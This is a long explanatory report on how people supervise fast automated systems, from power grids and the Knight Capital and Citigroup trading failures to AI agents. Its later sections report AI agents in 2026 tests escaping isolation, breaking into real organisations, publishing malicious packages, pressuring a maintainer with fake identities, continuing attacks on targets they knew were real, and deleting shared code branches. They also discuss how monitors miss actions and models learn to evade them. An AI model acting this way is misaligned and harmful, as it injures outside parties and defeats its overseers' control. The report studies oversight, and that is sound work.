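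These cases show that operators sometimes hesitate, but not how often, because investigators study blackouts closely and have less reason to study an evening when an operator prevented one by cutting off a single suburb. Ohio is not an example of hesitation, since the operators there did not know they had a decision to make. Bolder operators would not have prevented the blackout in Spain, where cutting off customers made the overvoltage worse.

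### Automation and AI in the control room

The expert panel recommends that Spain use automatic equipment for tasks that require a fast response. According to Power Magazine's summary, the recommendations include shunt reactors that connect automatically and solar and wind farms that respond to voltage. Staff would see how much reactive power they have in reserve and get earlier warnings of oscillations. Grid companies and power producers would also hold joint drills that test response times. The recommendations are voluntary, but Red Eléctrica (2026) reported in April that a new voltage-control service was already under way.

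None of these measures depends on AI. A relay that connects a reactor at a set voltage is simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly, though a badly chosen setting can do as much damage as the settings at the Spanish power stations did.

In December 2025 the US and Australian cyber security agencies and several partners published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as power grids. The agencies advise against letting large language models make safety decisions, and recommend that people keep oversight and that systems be designed to fail safely. They also warn that staff who depend on AI may lose skills, much as Bainbridge argued about earlier automation.

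Human oversight of an AI system would add little in a failure as fast as Spain's, because an operator would have only 78 seconds to correct the system. An AI tool could be more useful earlier. At 12:28, for example, it might have advised connecting more shunt reactors, and the operator would have had a few minutes to judge the advice.

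## Automated trading and the Knight Capital failure

Spain's control room had about 78 seconds to save its grid. Trading software can fail faster, but the losses usually build up minute by minute, so a late stop still limits them. On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to stop a faulty program and lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, described the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

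### The eighth server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. The router's servers still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would now keep trading indefinitely if switched on.

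In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. An order carrying the flag would start the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

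At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's system began sending staff emails that mentioned SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them in the 89 minutes before the market opened. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

### Forty-five minutes of trading

When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending child orders without stopping. SMARS made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 parent orders from customers. By the time the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed about $3.15 billion of others that it had sold without owning. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

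| Step | Events at Knight | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First sign | Emails name the router and the old function | from 8:01 |
| Noticing | Senior staff see a large position building up in one account | at the open, 9:30 |
| Diagnosing | Technology staff look for the cause while SMARS keeps trading | probably most of the 45 minutes |
| Deciding | Staff have no procedure for when to disconnect | unknown |
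| Acting | Staff remove the new code from the seven correct servers, which makes things worse | unknown |
| Taking effect | The orders stop | about 10:15 |

The SEC gives no clock times between the open and the stop, so the time spent on diagnosis can only be inferred. Diagnosis probably took up most of the delay, because staff noticed the position at the open and relied mainly on the technology team to find the fault in a live system.

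Knight's tools slowed its staff down. The account collected trades from several sources, so nobody could quickly trace them. The screen that displayed positions did not show the limits, sent no alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The emails would have pointed to the cause, but nobody used them after the market opened either.

The new code was correct, and when Knight removed it, the seven servers that had been working properly began running Power Peg too. Suspecting the new code was reasonable, because Knight had just installed it and the trouble began on its first day. The crew at Three Mile Island had also made matters worse by acting on a wrong diagnosis.

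Disconnecting SMARS would have stopped the faulty orders whatever their cause. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes, so disconnecting the system after 5 minutes might have limited the loss to roughly $50 million. This estimate is rough because the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later got rid of the shares. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

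An automatic limit would have stopped the orders much faster. Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. At their average rate of growth, the unwanted positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Even a limit of $100 million would have stopped the orders in about 41 seconds, before anyone could have worked out what was wrong.

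### Citigroup's $444 billion order

Ten years later, an incident at Citigroup in London began with a human error. On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), fined the firm a total of about £62 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe the order in detail.

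The trader had three chances to catch the mistake on screen. The first was a field that normally displayed the basket's value. Its price feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right for a sale. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The warning about the basket's total size was at the bottom, and it read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden. A final box gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The system had waited for human approval three times, but approval protects against a mistake only if the person reads what is on the screen.

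Automatic controls stopped most of the basket. The regulators distinguish soft blocks, which a trader can override, from hard blocks, which a trader cannot.

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444bn |
| Stopped by hard blocks on single orders | 58 | $248bn |
| Rejected for missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163bn |
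| Still able to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |
| Sold | parts of 283 | $1.4bn |

The amount sold was small partly because the trading algorithm was designed to spread its orders over the rest of the day. Spreading out the orders was a version of Bainbridge's remedy of slowing the machine, though Citigroup had chosen to do it to get a good price.

The orders went live at 08:56:40. At 09:07 the trader opened a risk screen to check a colleague's entry, saw a rapidly growing position in European shares and found the mistake. Cancelling the orders took several attempts and succeeded at 09:10:30. The mistake went unnoticed for more than 10 minutes, and diagnosis, decision and cancellation together took about three and a half minutes. At Knight, staff noticed the problem at once but could not find the cause.

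By 09:07 much of the harm to other investors had already happened. A broad index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first trades. Citigroup itself lost $48 million. To prevent the drop, someone would have had to act on the first alerts. The system generated 284 within 6 seconds, one for each oversized order, and sent them to staff who were covering for colleagues on leave and normally watched only clients' orders. They phoned around and read the news to find out why the market was falling, but didn't connect it to their own firm. If they had called the trader immediately, a three-and-a-half-minute response would have ended at about 09:00, when prices had already been falling for some time.

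A second monitoring team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the cancellation, and followed up four hours later.

Citigroup had earlier warnings about these controls. In May 2018, monitoring staff did not notice a rejected order until an auction had closed, and the firm lost $2.7 million. The PRA reports that the monitoring tool did not rank alerts by size, so staff worked through them one after another. In March 2020, during the pandemic's market swings, staff loosened a control that suspends a stock's orders after a large price move. They raised the trigger from 5% to 15% and did not review it until after the 2022 incident.

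The FCA concluded that a hard block on the basket's total value would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had had a $4 billion block since 2013, and London added the same limit 11 days after the mistake. That limit would stop another $444 billion order, but it still allows a basket almost 70 times the size the trader intended. Citigroup also cut the limit for each stock order from $2 billion to $250 million, which would catch some mistaken orders between those sizes.

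### Limits on orders before they reach the market

US brokers were already subject to a rule on such limits when Knight failed. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which applies to any broker that can send orders directly to an exchange. The broker must have controls that are reasonably designed to block three kinds of order:

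- orders that would take a customer or the whole firm over a preset credit or capital limit
- orders with an erroneous price or size
- orders that appear to be duplicates

Suppose a firm with a $100 million capital limit holds shares worth $70 million and has another $25 million in orders that exchanges have not yet filled. A new $10 million order would bring the total to $105 million, so the software must refuse it. Some of Knight's trading groups had limits that did not count unfilled orders. Under such a limit, the total would be only $80 million and the order would go through.

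The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, with limited exceptions, so that customers cannot switch them off. The chief executive must certify every year that the checks comply with the rule. Knight's chief executive had signed a defective certificate less than five months before the failure. In its reviews, the firm had mostly listed its existing controls without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule, far less than the firm's trading loss.

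The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, is more specific about what firms need. Britain kept it after leaving the EU. A firm must block orders with unusual prices, values or volumes, limit the number of messages it sends, and count how often a trading strategy has repeated itself. After a preset number of repetitions, the system must switch itself off until a designated person switches it back on.

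This last control, called a throttle, shuts off a strategy that would otherwise keep trading until a person interrupted it, and the strategy then stays off until a person approves it. A throttle on Power Peg would have stopped the orders and given Knight's staff as long as they needed to find the missed server.

### Stop controls and the people who use them

RTS 6 also requires "kill functionality", which means a firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unfilled orders immediately, on every exchange it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from, so that it can stop one strategy without stopping the rest. Citigroup's trader needed several attempts to cancel a single basket, which suggests that firms should also practise cancelling orders.

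RTS 6 requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and a risk team that does not report to that trader to monitor orders while the firm is sending them. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the event, but RTS 6 requires only a "timely" response from the people and sets no time limit. Citigroup's first alerts came within seconds, and nobody acted on them. The 284 alerts in 6 seconds were also an alarm flood, when a single line reporting one trader's 284 oversized orders would have been enough.

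A firm needs enough staff with the technical knowledge to run, monitor and test its algorithms. Its compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work, and they must be able to use the stop control themselves or directly contact someone who can.

The United States licenses some of these people individually. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees brokers, set out the requirement in *Regulatory Notice 16-21* (2016). Since 30 January 2017, anyone primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly changing an algorithm that trades shares has had to pass the Series 57 examination and register as a securities trader. So has anyone who supervises that work day to day. People who monitor a trading algorithm must be registered too, even if the firm bought it ready-made.

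FINRA argued that better education about securities rules could have prevented some of the misconduct it had seen. The examination therefore tests knowledge of trading and its rules but, unlike a reactor operator's simulator test, does not require candidates to handle a failing system. The requirement probably would not have applied to the technician who missed the eighth server, because FINRA exempts junior developers and staff who only install an algorithm on the firm's systems. FINRA wants at least one registered person at each firm to understand both the trading strategy and the code, which might have helped Knight diagnose the failure.

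### Halts and price bands

Exchanges have automatic protections that do not depend on any firm's controls. In the United States, trading halts across the whole stock market if the S&P 500 falls far enough below the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Effect |
|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day |

The first two thresholds apply only before 3:25 p.m., and each can trigger only one halt a day. The halts are automatic, so nobody has to defend an unpopular decision while prices are falling.

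Exchanges protect individual stocks with price bands, which block trades too far above or below a stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For most of the day the band is 5% for large companies and 10% for most others, with wider bands for shares priced at $3 or less. If a large company's shares have averaged $40, nobody can trade them below $38 or above $42. When the best available price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

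US exchanges introduced the price bands in April 2013, eight months after Knight's failure. The bands would have limited how far Knight could push each price but not how many shares it could buy. A market-wide halt would not have helped, because Knight was buying some stocks and selling others in similar amounts, so the index was unlikely to fall. Halts give people time to think when prices move sharply, but a firm can make ruinous trades without moving prices enough to trigger one.

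### The cost of stopping

A trading firm that cancels all its orders still owns whatever it has already bought. Knight stopped with positions of about $6.65 billion, far more than it could afford to keep. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks. Knight sold much of the rest to Goldman Sachs at a discount and needed $400 million from outside investors to survive. A trading firm therefore reaches a safe state only when it can afford to hold its positions, and using the stop control is only the first step. RTS 6 requires firms to plan how they will manage open orders and positions after a shutdown, and to be able to shut down without disrupting the market.

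That disruption can be serious if many firms stop together. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply within minutes and then recovered. According to the SEC and the futures regulator, many automated firms had paused trading because of the sudden price moves, as their own controls required. Each pause was prudent for the firm, but together they removed many of the buyers. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of moments earlier.

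The best-known evidence for trading halts comes from the same day. At 2:45:28 p.m. the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system paused trading in the main S&P 500 futures contract for 5 seconds. Selling pressure eased, and the price began to recover when trading resumed. Five seconds is too short for anyone to diagnose a market crash, so the pause must have helped in some other way, perhaps by giving buyers' software time to return to the market. Many individual shares kept falling after the futures began to recover.

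Halts may also speed up selling. Investors who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts, which brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect, and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam formalized the argument in 1994. China's experience in January 2016 seemed to confirm it. New rules stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, the first halt came within 15 minutes of the open. When trading resumed, prices reached the second threshold in about two minutes. Regulators suspended the rules that evening, after four trading days in force.

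The US halts did better in March 2020, when the S&P 500 fell by 7% on four days early in the pandemic. It did not reach the next threshold, 13%, on any of those days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended. However, its members had designed and run the system they were judging, and nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without a halt. Still, the comparison suggests that the spacing of the thresholds matters. The US thresholds are 6 percentage points apart, while China's were 2 points apart, so American investors have less reason to fear that another halt will stop them from selling minutes after trading resumes.

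Pauses in single stocks can cause a different problem. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 stocks and funds. While some shares were paused, dealers could not properly value the funds that held them, so they offered worse prices or withdrew. Overall, the evidence supports brief, widely spaced halts better than frequent ones, but it comes from a handful of bad days, each with its own causes.

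### Findings from 2025 and 2026

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) covered 10 firms that trade with their own money. All 10 had adequate pre-trade controls, and many checked orders on an internal server so that orders breaking a limit could not leave the firm. The weaknesses were mostly in how firms supervised those controls. Some firms had not written down who was responsible for them, and some compliance staff understood them poorly. Some firms also tested their algorithms against too narrow a range of market conditions. According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), two firms had to give formal assurances that they would make progress.

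These findings are encouraging about the type of control Knight lacked, but they rest on the firms' own assessments, other documents and meetings. The FCA reported no test of how quickly staff could notice a fault and cancel every order.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators in the EU, examined pre-trade controls in 2024 because of the May 2022 crash in Nordic share prices. It found that most firms had these controls but applied them in different ways and not always robustly. ESMA then issued guidance in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). According to Mondaq's *MiFID Monitor Q1 2026* (2026), the guidance covers hard and soft blocks, the distinction that mattered at Citigroup. ESMA (2026) said on publication that the briefing is not binding.

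According to ESMA, the rules on algorithms apply even when a trader approves each order, if a computer has chosen the order's price, timing or size. ESMA also expects a firm that uses another company's algorithm to be able to suspend it without asking that company. Having to contact the supplier first would delay the suspension.

ESMA advises firms to consider retesting an algorithm after they change its stop control or retrain a machine-learning component. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. A trader's experience of watching the algorithm can therefore become out of date without any obvious sign. When the algorithm does something odd, she first has to work out whether the cause is a fault or a recent retraining, while the algorithm continues to send orders.

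## AI agents and the incidents of 2026

An AI agent, like a trading algorithm, can take many steps while a person is still working out what the first one did. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, disclosed that agents in their tests had taken harmful actions against outside people or companies. Some of the steps took only minutes, but the people responsible had days or months to notice what was happening.

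All three organisations were running cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards to measure the most a model could do. The cases therefore don't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. They are better evidence about supervision, because each organisation knew it had reduced safeguards and had good reason to watch closely.

| Tests run by | Harmful activity began | Staff saw a first sign | Alarm | Tests stopped | Start to discovery |
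|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11 July | late May, in earlier runs | 19 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | 28 July | 28 July, within about an hour | about 3 days |
| Anthropic | April | 23 July | none | 23 July | about 3 months |

### OpenAI's missed signs

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI lists several earlier signs of trouble.

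| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert follows the failure of a shared server; staff take the server offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems |
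| 13 July | The intrusion ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raises an alert about activity inside OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI stops the test and tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved |

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the intrusion. The on-call staff traced it to the right test and found that agents were using a shared server to exchange messages and move through the network. Their diagnosis was largely correct, unlike that of the pipeline staff at Marshall, but they let the test run. They may have been slow to see a problem because a cybersecurity test is supposed to produce attacks.

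The people on call could advise on whether to stop, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how important the agents' messages were. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who decides to pause a run, isolate a system or restart it. It also concedes that some early signs could have led to an earlier response.

The alarm on 19 July came from agents' separate activity in OpenAI's own infrastructure, not from the attack on Hugging Face. Staff investigated and found the connection a day later. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and had already replaced some of the stolen credentials. According to The Record, the company logged more than 17,000 attack events, but when its staff tried to analyse them with leading AI models, they had to work around safety filters that blocked part of the work. The attacking agents ran without such filters.

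Stopping the test also did not stop the models everywhere. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model. The last shutdown came on 29 July, nine days after the first stop, when OpenAI found one more version.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI now uses software to check agents' written reasoning and actions for signs of trouble, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a flag. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and the people paged can end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

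This rule would have changed the outcome of the June alert, because that alert was genuine and the staff knew it was. It is stricter than Enbridge's 10-minute rule, which any explanation could satisfy. But a confident person can still wrongly declare an alert false, as the analysts at Marshall did. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page, much as a level 3 car stops when its driver doesn't take over.

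The two periods add up to an hour, and agents can do a lot in that time. An agent first obtained internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and within 26 minutes agents were sharing working credentials. An alert triggered by the break-in would have come too late to prevent that, so the rule depends on detecting the preparations. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible given how much happened beforehand, but designing an alarm for a future attack is harder than designing one for an attack that has already happened.

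Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own 91-page analysis. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their review left out the June decision to continue and the response after the alarm, which matter most for judging the supervisors.

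OpenAI also tightened the isolation of its test systems. It said in a separate statement that a significant number of training and testing jobs would stay paused until they met the new standard.

### AISI's one-hour response

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models and gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

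In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team received an alert about unusual data transfers. Staff running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. That left little time to seek permission, so the people who saw the alert probably had the authority to stop the runs or could quickly reach someone who did.

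But the activity had started on 25 July, so the agents had been acting for up to three days before anyone noticed. AISI had general security monitoring but no live monitoring specific to the test. Responding twice as fast would have saved its staff half an hour, while a suitable alarm might have saved days. Citigroup's mistaken order showed the same imbalance on a smaller scale.

AISI is now adding live monitoring that can flag or block actions that fall outside a test's limits. Staff will have to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. They will also check that agents can solve each task by the intended route, because some instructions had wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed.

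### Anthropic's search of old records

After OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found six runs in which agents had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations, as it reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

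The agents had internet access, although the test instructions stated otherwise, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment. Neither company had noticed. Anthropic's staff began the review on 23 July, stopped all cybersecurity tests that day and identified all three incidents the next day. They notified the affected organisations on 27 July. Two of them had not detected anything, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third.

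Nobody was watching these runs closely enough to interrupt them. People who reviewed the records afterwards, months later in the earliest cases, could only limit the remaining damage. In one run, an agent published a malicious package in a public software library, and it ran on 15 real systems before the library's automatic security system removed it after about an hour. Even a team as quick as AISI's might not have removed it sooner.

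The agents did not reliably stop themselves. An internal research model stopped its attack after its reasoning identified the target as real, but an older model, Opus 4.7, made the same identification in four runs and continued each time. Anthropic warns against drawing a trend from so few cases. In a September follow-up, it said its pre-release checks had not alerted it to misalignment this severe.

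Anthropic has since built software that detects attempts to leave a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company also asked outside testers to check that the test environment is isolated before every test, state clearly what is off limits and monitor each run continuously. It paused outside tests of unreleased models until these practices were in place.

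The same post describes a weakness in human review that better detection would not fix. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find flawed training tasks, such as those that reward cheating. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so the flawed tasks stayed in use longer. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

### Supervision in ordinary use

Most people who supervise an agent want it to write or change software for them, rather than testing its limits. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, approve fewer actions one by one and interrupt more often.

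| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with fully automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

A turn runs from the user's instruction until the agent stops. The typical turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a user who wants to interrupt usually has less than a minute. Very long turns became longer between October 2025 and January 2026, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

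Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still watching. The reasons for interrupting make this less reassuring, because about half of the interruptions were mostly to manage the work. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

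On Anthropic's service for software developers, people were involved in some way in 87% of AI agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. The analysis covers only Anthropic's models, and a Claude model classified the data, often without seeing what safeguards a customer had added.

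Watching an agent does not help if a single command does the damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's internal log in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code store. In Anthropic's adapted version, the user had asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and may have meant only those on their own computer. The agent searched for branches matching a pattern and issued the delete command. By the time a user could see the result, interrupting the agent could save only the branches it had not yet deleted.

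### Evidence of approval fatigue

Claude Code originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's account of auto mode, and 97% according to Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users were careless, but it does mean that a dangerous request arrives among many that users were right to approve.

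Anthropic tested whether people would notice a dangerous command in a permission request. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company and had them work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They failed more than 8 times in 10, whereas chemical engineers typically assume that an operator answering an alarm will fail 1 time in 10. An operator answering an alarm at least knows that something may be wrong, while a permission request looks the same whether or not the command is safe.

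Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a second AI model checks potentially harmful actions and blocks those that seem dangerous. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.0%, and the testers caught six of the 116 it missed. Having a person review every request as well would therefore have raised the share of blocked commands only to 89.6%, and that person would have had to read all the harmless requests too.

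Anthropic had an interest in these results, which support its decision in August to make auto mode the default on several of its plans. The testers were also working on projects that were not their own and had less to lose than a developer whose company depends on the code. Still, the gap is wide enough that more careful reviewers could do several times better than the testers and still do worse than the software.

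Anthropic's evidence from real work is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user did not explicitly request, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that constant approval requests don't keep people safe. He points out that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

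### What a supervisor needs to intervene

A person who reads every request may still not understand what the agent is doing. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), published in July by the research institute Data & Society, studies this problem in a computational biology laboratory. The biologists and computer scientists there were testing whether agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex could do ordinary research tasks by acceptable methods. They gave the agents repeatable tasks, then examined the results and the records of how the agents had produced them.

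One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then for the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. By chance, that fly's speed was close to the group's average, so the answer passed the automatic test. The researchers found the error only when they checked the agent's method.

From the fieldwork and earlier research, Passi and Singh identify four conditions for effective oversight:

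- **Knowledge:** the supervisor understands what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation:** she can see and interpret its actions, including the intermediate steps.
- **Control:** she can limit its tools and data, forbid some actions and require approval for others.
- **Timely intervention:** she can pause, redirect or reverse its work before errors build up.

The fourth depends on the other three. Passi and Singh argue that companies prefer to add a pause button or an approval request because these are easier to build than a clear account of what the agent has done. The user then takes the blame for failures she had little chance of preventing.

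More information can make observation harder. In another cited study, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a geography question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The record was 7,230 words long, about half an hour's reading at 240 words a minute. A supervisor who had to read that much before pressing a stop button would nearly always be too late.

The laboratory's lead researcher also had a more useful display, a simple graph of the left and right front legs that he used to check an analysis of walking flies. The two lines should rise and fall in turn, so he could see at a glance if something basic had gone wrong. The graph would not reveal an error that shifted every label by a single video frame. But unlike the screens at Milford Haven, such an overview lets a supervisor spot some failures while there is still time to act.

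The fieldwork explains how oversight can fail but doesn't measure how often it does. The researchers at the laboratory usually checked the agents' work after a run had ended, with no emergency under way. They also knew the science well, so an ordinary user with less knowledge and a deadline would probably catch fewer errors.

### Software that halts agents

The main argument for automatic monitoring is speed. Software can check an action before it takes effect, and its performance in Anthropic's experiment did not decline as sessions grew longer. OpenAI ran its automatic review system on some records from the Hugging Face incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

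But an automatic check has to balance missed dangers against false alarms. The first version of Anthropic's auto mode check has two stages. The first stage, a quick filter, blocked 8.5% of harmless actions on its own. Adding a slower second stage cut this to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 52 real cases. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the software detected the danger but mistook something the user had said earlier for permission.

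Auto mode still hands the decision to the user after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. She may not have followed the agent's work for an hour and now has to understand why it keeps trying something forbidden. She is like a driver who has to take over from an automated car, except that the agent waits for her. If no user is available, the software ends the task, which is usually safe for a coding agent.

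The monitor also needs to be independent of the agent. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the auto mode check so that they cannot lead the check to allow a harmful action. During training, a model may learn to avoid whatever its monitor detects, and Anthropic had to modify its monitoring software to reduce that risk.

### Narrower permissions

Limiting what an agent can reach is safer than judging each action, because it works even if nobody notices a problem. An agent that cannot connect to a production database cannot delete it. Willison favours running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

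The objection to limiting an agent's access is that the agent becomes less useful and somebody has to set up each new permission. Users often remove limits that slow them down. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had turned off permission checks or told the software to stop asking about certain kinds of commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks turned off.

Permissions also have to work as intended. Anthropic believed its test agents had no internet access, and OpenAI had designed its test environment to keep agents off the public internet. An untested limit can make supervision worse, because people watch less closely when they think the agent is contained. Anthropic now wants testers to have the model itself try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, before a test begins.

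### Shutdown drills

In a shutdown drill, staff practise stopping a running agent and measure how long it takes. AISI has shown that stopping a set of tests within an hour is feasible, in the terms the NRC uses for nuclear plants, but only repeated drills, with different staff and at inconvenient times, could show that it is reliable.

A drill might also have shown that OpenAI could stop one test quickly but needed days to find every version of a model. OpenAI is developing tools that let staff halt work by the type of job, agent or test. Staff will need to practise with these tools because the order of the steps matters. For example, if they end the agents' tasks but leave stolen credentials valid, other agents may still be able to use those credentials.

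Drills are expensive if they interrupt long training runs, although an organisation can practise on a small copy. They also test only the later part of the response, because the staff already know they are supposed to stop the agent, whereas OpenAI's on-call staff in June had to decide whether to do so. A more realistic drill would start with an ambiguous alert and let the staff decide.

### Approval for irreversible actions

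Agents could seek human approval only for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions on its developer service appeared irreversible. At that rate, a person would review about one in every 125 actions and have more time to consider each.

There is some evidence that people pay more attention to less routine questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. The comparison is imperfect, since people may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

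It is hard to decide which actions are irreversible and need a person's approval. Software has to classify each action before the person sees anything, and it may lack information about whether a backup exists or who else uses a file. Some harm also comes from a series of steps that each look reversible. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took many small steps over several days, and a person who saw only the irreversible ones might have approved them without knowing what came before.

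## Legal duties to supervise AI systems

Most organisations that run AI agents decide for themselves how closely people should supervise the agents. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, which requires human supervision of systems it classifies as high-risk. These include AI used to select job applicants, score credit, identify people from camera footage or run critical infrastructure. The Act divides this duty between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority.

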